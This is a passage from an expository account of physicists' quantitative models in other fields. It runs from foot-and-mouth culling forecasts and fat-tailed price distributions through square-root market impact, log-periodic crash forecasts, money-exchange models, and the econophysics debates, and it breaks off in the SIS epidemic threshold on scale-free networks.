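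The modelers' first defense was that they had based their models on this epidemic. King told Parliament that these were not just computer models, because the incubation period and other details came from the outbreak itself. The forecasts also matched what followed, and *Wrong, but Useful*, a study of how modelers deal with uncertainty, says the published comparisons appear very impressive. But the forecasts assumed that the cull would work, so their match with the later decline cannot show whether the cull caused it.

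Predicting which farms will be infected is a stricter test of a model than predicting national totals. *The performance of approximations of farm contiguity* reports that Keeling's model reproduced the regional pattern well but identified only about 12 percent of the farms that reported the disease. Tildesley, Deardon and colleagues (2008), in *Accuracy of models for the 2001 foot-and-mouth epidemic*, replied that two runs of the same model agree with each other about as poorly, because chance decides which farms catch the disease. That is a fair defense of the model as a description of the epidemic, but it is less reassuring about a policy of selecting particular farms for culling.

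Tildesley, Bessell, Keeling and colleagues (2009) simulated the epidemic with and without the cull in *The role of pre-emptive culling in the control of foot-and-mouth disease*. They concluded that culling all contiguous farms meant that fewer farms lost their livestock, and that the best amount of culling depends on how easily and how far the disease spreads. But their simulations came from the same family of models that the veterinarians distrusted, so they could not settle the argument.

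The length of the epidemic gives the modelers some independent support. New cases kept appearing until 30 September, six months after the peak. If each infected farm had infected an average of only 0.5 others, the disease would have died out within a couple of months. It evidently still spread easily in some areas despite the cull, and ending the cull there could have made the epidemic worse. A national rule is harder to defend, since local vets could often have seen that a particular neighboring farm had little contact with the infected one.

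### May's warning

May returned to the use of models in *Uses and Abuses of Mathematics in Biology* (2004), an essay in *Science*. One of his examples is Darwin, who thought that children inherit a blend of their parents' characteristics. Blending would halve the variation in a population every generation, so after ten generations less than a thousandth would be left, and natural selection would have almost nothing to work on. The engineer Fleeming Jenkin was among those who pointed out this problem. He reasoned correctly from a false assumption about inheritance. Gregor Mendel had found that parents pass on whole units, which preserves variation, but biologists took half a century to combine his finding with Darwin's theory.

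In 2004, May worried mainly about biologists without mathematical training. With computers, they could now choose plausible assumptions, fill in the parameters, often arbitrarily, and run a complicated model "without clear understanding of what is actually going on". Earlier modelers had needed enough mathematics to see how their assumptions led to their conclusions. He also objected to models with enormous detail in some parts and guesses in others. At the 1989 AIDS workshop, for example, one model, by the mathematician Klaus Dietz, had 33,750 types of partnership, while the workshop's values for the chance that a woman infects a man in one sexual act ranged from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10.

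## Fat tails and price impact in financial markets, 1963–2026

The AIDS modelers of 1989 had to guess many of their numbers, but people who study market prices rarely do, because exchanges record every trade. Physicists did their most solid work in economics on two questions that suit such data: how often prices make very large moves, and how far a large order pushes the price.

### Cotton prices and stable laws

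Benoît Mandelbrot, a mathematician at IBM, published a study of cotton prices in 1963. Bachelier had assumed that price changes follow the normal curve, but cotton prices had made far too many large moves to fit it. Mandelbrot instead proposed a family of distributions that Paul Lévy had worked out in the 1920s. Their tails follow a power law with an exponent below 2, and he estimated cotton's at about 1.7.

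Mathematicians call these distributions stable because adding independent draws from one of them gives the same shape, only wider. The normal curve is the only member of the family with a finite variance. With an exponent of 1.7, moves twice as large are about 3.2 times as rare, but each contributes four times as much to the variance. Every doubling of size therefore adds more than the last, and the total has no limit, so the variance calculated from longer and longer records would never settle. This was awkward for financial theory, which measures risk by variance.

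Economists tested the idea quickly. Eugene Fama reported in 1965 that stable laws described daily share returns better than the normal curve did, and others found exponents of about 1.6 to 1.8. But *Financial Return Distributions*, a 2021 review by the physicists Watorek, Kwapień and Drożdż, also describes studies in which the far tails fell off too fast for a stable law. R. R. Officer, for example, found tails thicker than the normal curve's but thinner than a stable law's.

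In 1991 the economists Dennis Jansen and Casper de Vries applied extreme value theory, the statistics of the largest observations in a sample, to American share returns. They found tail exponents above 2, which means the variance is finite. Adrian Pagan reached the same conclusion for both large gains and large losses in his 1996 review of the econometric literature, according to *Quantitative Methods in Finance* (2026). By then, specialists had largely answered Mandelbrot's question of whether the variance was finite.

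### The inverse cubic law

Physicists took it up again in the 1990s. Rosario Mantegna and Eugene Stanley of Boston University reported in 1995 that a stable law fitted the middle of the distribution of changes in the S&P 500 index, but that the far tails fell off exponentially. Three years later, Stanley's group used much more data and found a different shape for the tails.

Gopikrishnan, Meyer and colleagues (1998), in *Inverse Cubic Law for the Distribution of Stock Price Variations*, used a record of every trade on the three main American stock markets in 1994 and 1995. They calculated the price change of the 1,000 largest companies in every five-minute interval and divided it by each company's typical change, so that they could pool the companies into about 40 million observations. Between 2 and 100 standard deviations, the chance of a move larger than a given size fell as a power law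 of that size, with an exponent of 3.1 for gains and 2.84 for losses. The corresponding exponents for thirteen years of the S&P 500 were 2.93 and 3.02.

An exponent of 3 rules out Mandelbrot's stable laws and implies a finite variance. Moves twice as large are eight times as rare and each contributes four times as much to the variance, so every doubling in size adds half as much as the last. The fourth moment, the average of the fourth power of the moves, is infinite, because doubling the size multiplies the fourth power by 16 but makes the moves only eight times as rare. Statisticians need the fourth moment to say how accurately a sample measures the variance. Because it is infinite, estimates of the variance converge slowly and depend heavily on the few largest moves.

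Extreme price moves are far more common under an inverse cubic law than under the normal curve. Suppose that 2.3 percent of five-minute moves are gains of more than two standard deviations, as the normal curve implies. Under an inverse cubic law, gains of more than ten standard deviations are 5³, or 125, times as rare. That is about 1 in 5,500. A share has about 20,000 five-minute trading intervals a year, so it would make three or four such gains a year. Under the normal curve the chance is about 1 in 10²³, and the average wait would be hundreds of millions of times the age of the universe.

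The same arithmetic makes Long-Term Capital Management's loss on 21 August 1998 look less exceptional. The loss was about 12 times the fund's typical daily gain or loss. If the fund's daily results had followed an inverse cubic law, it would have had such a day about once in 40 years.

The law was less new than it looked, because econometricians had already estimated exponents above 2. Gopikrishnan and colleagues cited Pagan's review, but they compared their result only with the normal curve, stable laws and Mantegna and Stanley's hybrid. The physicists added far more data, a fit that reached much further into the tail, and the suggestion that one exponent might hold everywhere.

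### Volatility clustering

Stanley's group found that the power law for individual shares kept roughly the same exponent from five-minute price changes up to changes over about 16 days, so the changes could not have been independent. Sums of independent changes with a finite variance approach the normal curve. Sixteen trading days contain more than 1,200 five-minute intervals, so if the changes had been independent, those over 16 days would have looked much closer to normal than the five-minute ones.

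Mandelbrot observed in 1963 that "large changes tend to be followed by large changes, of either sign." After a big fall, it is hard to predict whether the price will rise or fall the next day, but another big move is more likely than usual. Economists and physicists call this volatility clustering. It helps produce fat tails because a mixture of calm and turbulent days has more extreme moves than a normal distribution with the same average variance.

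The standard model came from an economist. Robert Engle, who had a master's degree in physics before he took a doctorate in economics, published it in 1982, and his student Tim Bollerslev extended it in 1986 under the name GARCH. In a simple version, with changes in percent,

tomorrow's variance = 0.02 + 0.1 × (today's change)² + 0.88 × today's variance

On an ordinary day the variance is 1, so the typical move is 1 percent. After a 5 percent fall, the next day's variance is 0.02 + 2.5 + 0.88, or 3.4, and the typical move rises to 1.8 percent. The extra variance then shrinks by 2 percent a day, so half of it remains after about 34 trading days.

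Bouchaud notes that in real markets the correlation between the sizes of price moves decays slowly, often roughly as a power law, whereas in GARCH models it decays exponentially. He and others prefer models in which volatility has no single memory span. One such family, which practitioners call rough volatility, uses fractional Brownian motion, a process with long-range dependence that Mandelbrot introduced to the study of prices in the 1960s.

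### Other markets and other years

A universal exponent should not depend on the year. Drożdż, Forczek and colleagues (2007), in *Stock market return distributions*, repeated the analysis for 1,000 large American companies from December 1997 to December 1999. The exponent was 3.08 for one-minute changes, 4.0 for 16-minute changes and 5.9 for daily ones. From May 2004 to May 2006, even the one-minute exponents of stock indexes were well above 3, at 4.12 for the S&P 500, 3.56 for the German DAX and 4.28 for the Polish WIG20. With an exponent of 4, moves beyond ten standard deviations are 625 times as rare as moves beyond two, compared with 125 times for an exponent of 3.

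Drożdż and colleagues suggested that markets were processing information faster, so that what once took days now took minutes. Watorek and colleagues, two of whom had worked on the earlier study, no longer saw this acceleration in data from 2017 to 2020. They still found the cubic law a reasonable reference for intervals of up to a few minutes, but concluded that it "cannot be called 'a law'" because so many assets have other exponents or no power law.

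The exponent can also vary within one market. Mu and Zhou (2010), in *Nonuniversal distributions of stock returns in an emerging market*, examined one-minute price changes for all the A-shares on China's two exchanges from January 2004 to June 2006. The exponents of individual shares clustered around 3 but ranged from 2 to 5. On average, the exponent was about 0.5 higher for a company ten times as large, so smaller companies had fatter tails. Size explained only about a tenth of the variation between shares, and some of the rest must be estimation error.

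Long daily records support the cubic law better than Drożdż's results would suggest. *Estimating the tail index of Pareto-type distributions from geometric records* (2026) finds that daily changes in the Dow Jones index from 1985 to 2025 are consistent with the law. Those forty years include the crash of 1987 and the crisis of 2008, whereas a two-year sample includes at most a few extreme days. An exponent that depends on the years chosen is not a constant of nature, but it can still be a useful summary for risk managers.

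### Straight lines on logarithmic plots

A power law is a straight line on a graph with two logarithmic axes, and the line's slope gives the exponent. Physicists often identified power laws by fitting a line to such a graph. Other curves can also look nearly straight over a limited range, including stretched exponentials, which have a finite fourth moment. The points on a cumulative plot also depend on each other, because the count of moves above 5 percent includes all those above 10 percent, so an ordinary regression understates the error in the exponent.

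Aaron Clauset, Cosma Shalizi and Mark Newman published a stricter procedure in 2009. It estimates the exponent by maximum likelihood, picks the cutoff above which the power law fits best, and compares the power law with rival distributions. If n moves exceed the cutoff, the maximum-likelihood estimate is

α = n / Σ ln(x / cutoff)

where the sum runs over those n moves. Take moves of 5.5, 6, 7 and 10 percent. With a cutoff of 5 percent the estimate is 3.1, and with a cutoff of 5.8 percent, which drops the smallest move, it is 3.9. The standard error is roughly α/√n, so four moves give an error of about 1.5, and an error of 0.1 takes about 900 independent moves. Because volatility clusters, real moves carry less information than that formula assumes, as Pagan and a colleague pointed out in 1997.

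The stricter method still leaves some choices. *Does the Power-Law Advantage in the Tails Outweigh the Global q-Gaussian Description?* (2026) notes that the estimated cutoff and exponent still depend on the data. *Why you should also use OLS estimation of tail exponents* (2024) defends regression. In its estimates for daily changes in the S&P 500, maximum-likelihood results vary more than regression results as the cutoff moves, though the exponent is again about 3.

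The 1998 study stands up to this criticism fairly well. Its main exponents came from straight-line fits, but Gopikrishnan and colleagues also extrapolated the local slope of the curve, using only moves above five standard deviations, and got 2.84 for gains and 2.73 for losses. These estimates are still near 3 and well above 2, but they suggest that the error of ±0.03 on the first estimate for gains, 3.1, was much too small.

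### The square-root law of price impact

A fund that wants a million shares seldom buys them in one go. It splits the purchase, which traders call a metaorder, into many small child orders. The price still tends to rise as it buys. Under the square-root law, the average rise is

I = Yσ√(Q/V)

where Q is the size of the metaorder, V the volume that the whole market trades in a day, σ the daily volatility, and Y a number of about 1 or somewhat less. If a share moves 2 percent on a typical day and Y is 0.5, buying 1 percent of the day's volume raises the price by about 0.1 percent. Buying four times as much raises it by 0.2 percent.

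In economists' standard model, which Albert Kyle published in 1985, the price rises in proportion to the size of the order. Under the square-root law, it rises with the square root of the size instead. The law is also odd in that the impact, to a good approximation, does not depend on how quickly a fund trades.

Between 2005 and the early 2020s, researchers measured the exponent for shares, futures, options and Bitcoin and got values from 0.4 to 0.7. Most used the records of a single bank or fund, which might not be typical. Sato and Kanazawa (2024), two Kyoto physicists, avoided that problem in *Does the square-root price impact law belong to the strict universal scalings?* The Tokyo Stock Exchange's owner gave them every order from January 2012 to November 2019, with codes that let them work out which orders came from the same trader. They treated a trader's run of buy orders, or of sell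 orders, within a day as one metaorder.

Sato and Kanazawa had 2,299 stock samples, counting a company twice if it appeared both before and after a 2015 change in the trading system. The exponents had a mean of 0.489 and a standard deviation of 0.071. To find out how much of that spread was noise, they simulated prices that obeyed the square-root law exactly, with an exponent of 0.5, and measured them in the same way. The simulated exponents also averaged 0.489, with a standard deviation of 0.062. Correcting for this small bias raises the mean in the real data to 0.500. Exponents measured separately for each of the 1,293 most active traders averaged 0.493.

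This is much stronger evidence for universality than the cubic law ever had. But it comes from one exchange, and because metaorders are limited to a single day, a purchase that lasts a week is split into several.

### Connecting the two laws

In 2003 the economist Xavier Gabaix and three of the Boston physicists, Gopikrishnan, Vasiliki Plerou and Stanley, proposed an explanation for the cubic law. If the sizes of large orders follow a power law with exponent 1.5, and an order moves the price in proportion to the square root of its size, then a price move exceeds x when the order exceeds a constant times x². The probability of that falls as (x²)^(−1.5), which is x^(−3).

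In their model, the square root came from the way dealers charge for the risk of holding large positions. The model's impact exponent equals the order-size exponent minus 1, so an order-size exponent of 1.5 gives the square root, but 1.3 should give an impact exponent of 0.3, and 1.7 should give 0.7. Farmer and Lillo, two physicists, soon objected that impact differs between markets and even between shares, that it grows more slowly than the square root, and that order volumes do not follow a power law.

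The Tokyo data contradict part of that objection but also count against the model. Impact did follow the square root, but when Sato and Kanazawa plotted each stock's impact exponent against its order-size exponent, they found no relation. A rival model by Farmer, Lillo and two colleagues, based on the number of child orders, failed the same test. The model of Gabaix and his coauthors had seemed right because the average order-size exponent happens to be near 1.5. If impact always follows the square root while order-size exponents vary from stock to stock, their derivation of the cubic law would give different stocks different tail exponents.

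### Why a square root?

In 2025 Bouchaud, Kanazawa and two colleagues reported a "double" square-root law in the Tokyo data. A single child order moves the price in proportion to the square root of its own size, and the effect then fades as one over the square root of time. When equal, evenly spaced orders follow one another, their combined effect therefore grows roughly as the square root of the number of orders. After one hundred orders the price has moved about 18.6 times as far as the latest order alone would move it, and after four hundred about 38.6 times as far.

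They also shuffled the traders' identities, and the made-up metaorders followed the same law. *Generating realistic metaorders from public data* (2025) reports a similar result for European stock-index futures, using only public records and imaginary traders. Bouchaud and his coauthors concluded that impact is mechanical, and that prices move because someone traded, whether or not the trader knew anything. Since the law holds even for metaorders nobody placed, it may also partly describe the market's total flow of orders.

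Models with simple fading effects also wrongly predict how price impact depends on trading speed. If a fund takes ten times as long to buy the same amount, earlier effects have more time to fade, so these models predict that the impact would drop by a factor of √10, or about 3.2. Real data show no such drop.

Bonart (2026), in *Diffusive in plain sight*, proposed a way around this by defining a trader's impact as the difference between the actual price and what the price would have been without that trader. Arbitrageurs remove predictable patterns, so both prices should be random walks. For a trader without special information, the difference must then be a random walk too. The typical size of a random walk grows as the square root of the number of steps, which here are trades, so the impact doesn't depend on how fast the trader trades.

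Bouchaud, Mastromatteo and Tóth (2026), in *On Bonart's interpretation of the Square-Root Impact Law*, object that Bonart has explained the typical size of the impact rather than its average. A random walk that starts at zero strays further over time, but its average position is still zero. The law concerns the average price rise after a purchase. For that to grow as a square root, each new child order must move the price less than the one before, so the market's response would have to depend on when the metaorder began. Trades are anonymous, and Bouchaud and colleagues doubt that markets can sort them by trader. Bonart answers that he means a trader's steady stream of orders, to which the market adapts without identifying anyone. On one reading of his argument, an isolated order placed long after the previous one should break the law. Bouchaud and colleagues, all at the investment firm CFM,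 say their data don't seem to show this, but they are checking again.

Bouchaud and colleagues start from volume. Suppose M independent orders, half of them purchases, share a day's trading equally, and each moves the price by Yσ(1/M)^δ. Together they contribute M × Y²σ² × M^(−2δ) to the day's variance, which is the same share of the total for any number of orders only if δ is 1/2. This short derivation does not require traders to detect the orders, but it assumes that metaorders account for a fixed share of volatility, and Bouchaud and colleagues admit that they have no underlying reason for this. Bonart and Bouchaud had written a textbook on markets together in 2018, so this is a disagreement among specialists, even if many of them trained as physicists.

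### Risk limits and trading costs

Banks and regulators came to account for volatility clustering mostly through economists' GARCH models, which let a risk limit tighten after a bad week. They have been slower to allow for fat tails. For years, international bank rules relied on value at risk, the loss that a bank should exceed on only 1 percent of days. That loss is 2.33 standard deviations under the normal curve and 2.62 under a common fat-tailed curve with exponent 3 and the same variance, so the choice of curve hardly matters at this threshold. The loss exceeded on one day in a thousand is 3.1 standard deviations under the normal curve and 5.9 under the fat-tailed one.

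In 2016 the Basel Committee, which sets these rules, replaced value at risk with expected shortfall, the average loss on the worst 2.5 percent of days. This gives some weight to how bad those days are. Expected shortfall is 2.34 standard deviations under the normal curve, almost the same as value at risk, but 2.9 under the fat-tailed curve. Banks can use either measure without assuming that the exponent is exactly 3.

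Sato and Kanazawa write that institutional investors use the square-root law to estimate what a large trade will cost. If the price rises along a square-root curve during the purchase, the average extra price is two-thirds of the final rise. In the earlier example, a fund that buys $10 million of a share with a daily volume of $1 billion pays about $6,700 extra. For a $40 million purchase, the extra cost is about $53,000, or eight times as much. Under a linear rule, it would be sixteen times as much.

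The prefactor Y matters as much as the exponent for such estimates, and researchers agree on it less. Sato and Kanazawa, who measured volatility as the gap between the day's highest and lowest prices, found an average Y of 0.84 for shares and 1.5 for individual traders. *Empirical Confirmation of the Square-Root Law of Market Impact* (2026) covers 178 days of trading in Apple shares, for which a square root fitted better than a straight line or a logarithm. Correcting for bias lowered Y from 0.69 to 0.34, which would halve the estimated cost of every trade.

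## Crash forecasts, money-exchange models and the economists' complaints, 1987–2026

In September 1987, a month before the October crash, the physicists Philip Anderson and David Pines and the economist Kenneth Arrow held a conference in Santa Fe, New Mexico, on the economy as a complex system. Most economists at the time believed that people forecast rationally and that markets are efficient. According to Bouchaud, Anderson asked them, "Do you guys really believe that?"

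Many physicists who later took up economics shared his doubts. But crashes are rare, and nobody records how much money each person holds, so models of crashes and money holdings are much harder to test than models of everyday price changes.

### Sornette's crash forecasts

Didier Sornette, a physicist who had studied earthquakes and the breaking of materials, argued in the 1990s that crashes have a recognizable build-up. Rising prices attract buyers who imitate one another, and their buying makes prices rise faster still. Sornette and Cauwels (2014), in *Financial bubbles*, describe a bubble as a series of corrections and rebounds that come faster and faster. The equation is

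ln P = A + B(t_c − t)^α + C(t_c − t)^α cos[ω ln(t_c − t) + φ]

where P is the price, t is the date and t_c is the date when the bubble is most likely to end. In a typical bubble B is negative and α lies between 0 and 1, so the price climbs ever more steeply. It stays finite at t_c, unlike von Foerster's population, but its slope becomes infinite. The cosine adds waves that depend on the logarithm of the time left, so each wave is shorter than the last by the same factor. If ω is 9, each lasts about half as long as the one before. This pattern is called log-periodic, and fitting it means estimating seven numbers.

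Johansen, Sornette and Ledoit (1999), in *Predicting Financial Crashes Using Discrete Scale Invariance*, reported the pattern before eight crashes between 1929 and 1998. They had found it mostly by examining crashes they already knew about.

In 1995 Sornette privately told Jean-Pierre Aguilar of the investment firm CFM that Japanese government bonds might crash that August. Aguilar spent $1 million on put options, less than 1 percent of the money CFM managed. No sudden crash came, and CFM avoided a loss only by trading carefully. In 1998 *Are Financial Crashes Predictable?*, by Laloux, Potters, Bouchaud and others, made the bet public. Bouchaud had written an early paper on the pattern with Sornette and Johansen.

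Johansen replied in *Comment on "Are financial crashes predictable?"* that the bonds did fall substantially after August 1995, though too slowly for a conventional crash. Laloux and colleagues answered in *Reply to Johansen's comment* that a put is worthless if the price is still above the strike when it expires. They admitted that they had first given the wrong month for the forecast, and said that one failure did not refute the theory. They objected that Sornette's side had reported a successful bet on the fall of October 1997 without mentioning the failed one.

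The 1997 case shows the method at its best. Laloux and colleagues picked out the main low points of the S&P 500 index from 1994 onward. The gaps between the first four were 403, 182 and 97 days, each about half as long as the one before. This pattern put the next low about 48 days later, and it came after 44, in the October fall. Laloux and colleagues had made this forecast in advance but thought the evidence too thin to bet on. By the same rule, another low should have followed about 20 days later, but it did not.

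James Feigenbaum, who had independently proposed the pattern with the physicist Peter Freund in 1996, examined S&P 500 data from before the 1987 crash. In 2001 he reported that the waves were not statistically significant if he left out the last year.

Brée, Challet and Peirano (2010), in *Prediction accuracy and sloppiness of log-periodic functions*, found that t_c would be hard to estimate precisely even if the theory were true. A change in t_c barely affects how well the curve fits, because changes in ω and φ can make up for it. They generated 1,000 artificial price series from the equation, adding noise like that in Hong Kong share prices before the 1987 crash. The average estimate of t_c became accurate about 60 trading days before the true date. But a forecaster has only one series, and the standard deviation of a single estimate was about half the time left. With 60 days to go, the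 95 percent range therefore runs from about tomorrow to 120 days ahead.

### The Financial Bubble Experiment

In November 2009 Sornette's group at ETH Zurich began registering its forecasts. The researchers put each forecast in a document and published only its digital fingerprint, a code that changes if anyone alters the file. Six months later they released the documents, so they could not hide failures or change the dates.

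In the first round of *The Financial Bubble Experiment* (2009), Sornette, Woodard and colleagues made four forecasts. For each, they gave a period in which they thought the bubble had a 60 percent chance of ending, and a longer one with a 90 percent chance.

| Asset | 60 percent window | Largest later fall | The group's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brazilian shares | 27 Oct–29 Nov 2009 | 11% | success |
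| European corporate bonds | 27 Oct 2009–16 Jan 2010 | 0.7% | bubble had ended before the forecast |
| Gold | 5 Nov 2009–25 Feb 2010 | 13% | success |
| Cotton | 31 Dec 2009–16 Mar 2010 | 12% | partial success, bubble still growing |

The group counted Brazil as a success because rapid growth gave way to a plateau within the window, although the 11 percent fall came about two weeks after even the wider window closed. The falls are unremarkable, since the largest fall over six months in a random walk with no trend and a volatility of 20 percent a year averages about 16 percent. Gold soon recovered, and in September 2011 it cost over 50 percent more than at its 2009 peak.

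A larger round in November 2010 identified 27 bubbles and gave dates for 25 of them. Woodard, Sornette and Fedorovsky (2010), in *The Financial Bubble Experiment*, scored each forecast −1, 0 or 1, and called the scoring "somewhat subjective". Fifteen of the 25 dates scored 1, five scored 0, three scored −1 and two had no score. However, 20 of the 25 assets had a major correction within three days of the last data the group used, so the successes largely reflect one event across many markets. The experiment also had no comparison group of assets without the pattern. Registering forecasts was a great improvement on finding patterns in old crashes, but these scores do not show that the model beats chance.

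In 2015 the economists Peter Phillips, Shuping Shi and Jun Yu published a statistical test for explosive price growth, which can flag a bubble but does not forecast when it will end. *Identifying and Quantifying Financial Bubbles with the Hyped Log-Periodic Power Law Model* (2025) credits the test with warnings two to three months before collapses in the S&P 500. The paper's own method combines Sornette's equation with machine learning. Researchers still fit the equation to past bubbles, and *Universal Dynamics of Financial Bubbles in Isolated Markets* (2025) does so for Iranian shares.

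### Money as energy

In 2000 Adrian Drăgulescu and Victor Yakovenko, the physicist who later fitted a curve with a peak to world population, compared people trading money to gas molecules exchanging energy in collisions. In their model, two people with m₁ and m₂ dollars meet, and the first pays the second a random amount d. They then have m₁ − d and m₂ + d, so the total is unchanged. Nobody may go into debt.

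Let P(m) be the share of people who have m dollars. After many meetings the distribution stops changing, because each exchange happens as often as its reverse. If the payment rule treats both directions alike, this requires

P(m₁)P(m₂) = P(m₁ − d)P(m₂ + d)

The two sides have the same total, so the product can depend only on the sum of the two amounts. Only an exponential function has this property. If T is the average amount per person, which plays the role of temperature, then

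P(m) = (1/T)e^(−m/T)

If everyone in the model starts with $1,000, about 63 percent eventually have less than that. The poorer half then hold 15 percent of the money and the richest tenth hold 33 percent, even though nobody is more skilled or hardworking than anyone else. Yakovenko and his colleagues also found that American incomes follow an exponential curve for all but the top few percent of people, whose incomes follow a power law. But the model describes how much money people hold at one moment, not their yearly income.

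The main objection is that these payments only move money around. Suppose a baker buys flour for $10 and sells the bread for $30. In the model, the baker randomly loses $10 and then randomly gains $30. The model leaves out the bread and the work that made it worth more than the flour. In a real economy, production makes both sides of a trade better off and raises total income over time.

The first model also left out saving. In 2000, Anirban Chakraborti and Bikas Chakrabarti added a simple form of it by letting each person hold back a fixed share of their money in every exchange. Almost nobody then ends up with nothing, and the most common holding is well above zero. If saving rates differ from person to person, the largest holdings follow a power law. The omission therefore matters, because saving changes the shape of the distribution. But people in these versions save only by keeping money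 out of an exchange, and nobody invests it.

### "Worrying trends" and the replies

Four economists who sympathized with econophysics criticized it in 2006. Gallegati, Keen and colleagues, in *Worrying trends in econophysics*, had four concerns:

1. Econophysicists did not know what economists had already done.
2. They resisted more rigorous statistics.
3. They expected to find universal regularities in many kinds of economic activity.
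4. Their theoretical models were often unsuitable, especially those that treated money or income like conserved energy.

The four economists did credit physicists with useful work on financial data, such as using random matrix theory to show how unreliable measured correlations between shares are. A fund choosing among 500 shares needs 124,750 correlations, and a few years of daily prices give a noisy estimate of each. The theory predicts what pure noise would look like, so analysts can discard most of the noise. Laloux, Bouchaud and two colleagues applied the theory to American shares in 1999.

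Cosma Shalizi, a physicist turned statistician, thought the criticism fair but too mild. In *Why Oh Why Can't We Have Better Econophysics?* (2007), a blog essay he called a rant, he blamed physicists' training. Statistical physicists, he wrote, learn no statistics. They can usually run a simulation for longer, so they seldom need to analyze scarce data carefully. They also spend years studying critical points, where universality really holds, and so learn to assume that details don't matter.

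In *Response to "Worrying Trends in Econophysics"*, the physicist Joseph McCauley agreed with some of the criticism. He wrote that money is not conserved, because banks create and destroy it through credit, and that physicists had no good reason to expect universal exponents in markets. He also thought the log-periodic model had too many free parameters to be falsifiable. But he pointed out that most of the leading groups did not assume conserved money, and he rejected the advice to learn from economics because he thought its standard textbooks were wrong and would eventually disappear.

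Shalizi answered this well in his essay. He agreed that the economists' model of rational people is false, but pointed out that classical physics is too, since it implies that ordinary matter should collapse. Physicists still learn it because it works well under many conditions. People who want to replace a theory also need to know where it works.

Ten years later, Paul Ormerod, one of the four critics, reported in *Ten years after "Worrying trends in econophysics"* (2016) that the same neglect of economics and statistics still held the field back. He added that many econophysicists thought good science was enough, when they also needed to consider what policymakers have reason to care about. Bouchaud thought the field had had "very little" impact on mainstream economics. He also thought it had produced too many very bad papers, but he blamed economists more. Both explanations can be true,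 but they don't account for the difference between subjects, since economists had taken part in the work on fat tails from the start.

### Ergodicity economics

The physicist Ole Peters started a similar quarrel with *The ergodicity problem in economics*, published in *Nature Physics* in 2019. If a bet raises your wealth by 50 percent on heads and cuts it by 40 percent on tails, you gain 5 percent per toss on average. But one head and one tail multiply your wealth by 1.5 × 0.6, or 0.9, so a typical player loses about 5 percent per toss. After 100 tosses, a large crowd of players who each started with $100 would average about $13,000 because of a few extremely lucky players, while the typical player would have about 52 cents.

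A process is ergodic if the average over many people equals the average for one person over a long time. This bet is not ergodic. Peters argued that economists had wrongly relied on averages over possible outcomes, then invented psychological explanations for why people refuse such bets. He proposed that people instead maximize the growth of their wealth over time.

When gains and losses are percentages of wealth, this rule is the same as maximizing the average logarithm of wealth, which Daniel Bernoulli had proposed in 1738. Economists had long since generalized Bernoulli's idea into expected utility theory, in which the value of money can follow other curves. In 2020 the decision theorists Jason Doctor, Peter Wakker and Tong Wang replied in the same journal that Peters had misdescribed this theory, which does not assume ergodicity. The theory also covers one-time choices, such as whether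 to insure a house for a year, where a long-run growth rate is of little help.

Peters's approach makes a testable prediction, that people should become more cautious when gains and losses are percentages of their wealth than when they are fixed sums. An experiment in Copenhagen with 18 people found roughly this. The result is evidence about how people handle risk, but it is limited support for a new foundation of economics.

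### Agent-based models at central banks

Agent-based models, which simulate many individual people and firms, fared better, though some of the early ones had the faults that Shalizi described. In the minority game, which Damien Challet and Yi-Cheng Zhang devised in 1997 from a puzzle by the economist Brian Arthur, players repeatedly choose between two options, and those in the smaller group win. Each player has a few fixed tables that give a choice for each sequence of recent results, and uses the table that would have done best so far. Bouchaud considers the game one of the field's most compelling models. Shalizi objected that psychologists and economists had found in experiments that people in competitive situations behave nothing like these players. Nobody had shown that the game's results would hold with more realistic players.

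Researchers working with central banks included much more of that detail. In 2016 Rafa Baptista, the physicist Doyne Farmer and several Bank of England economists published a model of the British housing market in which simulated households rent, buy, sell and let out homes. They tested a rule that allowed only 15 percent of new mortgages to exceed 3.5 times the borrower's income, and found that it reduced swings in house prices in the model. The Bank had introduced a similar but looser limit in 2014, so the model did not prompt the policy, but it could help show how such a rule works.

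A 2023 study by Sebastian Poledna, the economist Cars Hommes and two colleagues tested an agent-based model of Austria out of sample. Its forecasts of growth and other economy-wide measures were competitive with those of standard economic models. Hommes also helped the Bank of Canada build a Canadian version. The case for these models is therefore that they forecast about as well as standard models and also show what happens to particular industries and households.

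In 2026 Chakrabarti and Thomas Lux, one of the four critics of 2006, both helped write the *Social Physics* manifesto. Kertész and colleagues call the comparison of money with a gas "illuminating but incomplete", since people also produce, inherit and borrow wealth and pay taxes on it. They want physicists to work closely with social scientists and do not claim to replace them, whereas McCauley had hoped to.

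## Epidemics on scale-free networks, 2001–2026

Alessandro Vespignani, an Italian physicist who had studied fractals and avalanches, entered epidemiology in 2001 with a result that contradicted one of the field's basic ideas, that an infection dies out if it spreads too weakly. He now works closely with epidemiologists, as Kertész and colleagues want physicists to do.

### The missing threshold

A network consists of nodes, such as people or computers, and the links between them. In a scale-free network, the share of nodes with k links falls as a power of k, so a few nodes, called hubs, have far more links than the rest. Network researchers usually quote the exponent of this power, which is one more than the tail exponent, so the variance in the number of links is infinite when their exponent is 3 or less.

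Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani began *Epidemic spreading in scale-free networks* with reports of 814 computer viruses that the trade magazine Virus Bulletin had collected from 1996 to 2000. Some types typically survived for about 14 months, although antivirus software usually came out within days or weeks. Yet even the successful viruses infected only a tiny fraction of computers. In the standard model, an infection can persist at such a low level only if its spreading rate is barely above the epidemic threshold, and it would be a strange coincidence if that were true of every virus.

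Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani used a model in which infected nodes recover and can then catch the infection again. Epidemiologists call it SIS, for susceptible-infected-susceptible. Time is measured in average infections, so an infected node recovers at rate 1, and it infects each healthy neighbor at rate λ. If ρₖ is the infected share of the nodes with k links, then

dρₖ/dt = −ρₖ + λk(1 − ρₖ)Θ

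The first term represents recovery and the second represents new infections. A healthy node with k links catches the infection at a rate that depends on Θ, the chance that a given link leads to an infected node. Physicists call this a mean-field equation because it replaces each node's actual neighbors with an average.

A randomly chosen link is more likely to lead to a hub, in proportion to the hub's number of links. If P(k) is the share of nodes with k links and ⟨k⟩ is the average number of links, then

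Θ = Σ kP(k)ρₖ / ⟨k⟩

Once the infection has settled at a steady level, dρₖ/dt is zero and ρₖ equals λkΘ/(1 + λkΘ). While the infection is rare, this is close to λkΘ. Substituting that into the formula for Θ multiplies Θ by λ⟨k²⟩/⟨k⟩, where ⟨k²⟩ is the average of the squares. The infection can persist only if this factor is greater than 1, so the threshold is

λc = ⟨k⟩/⟨k²⟩

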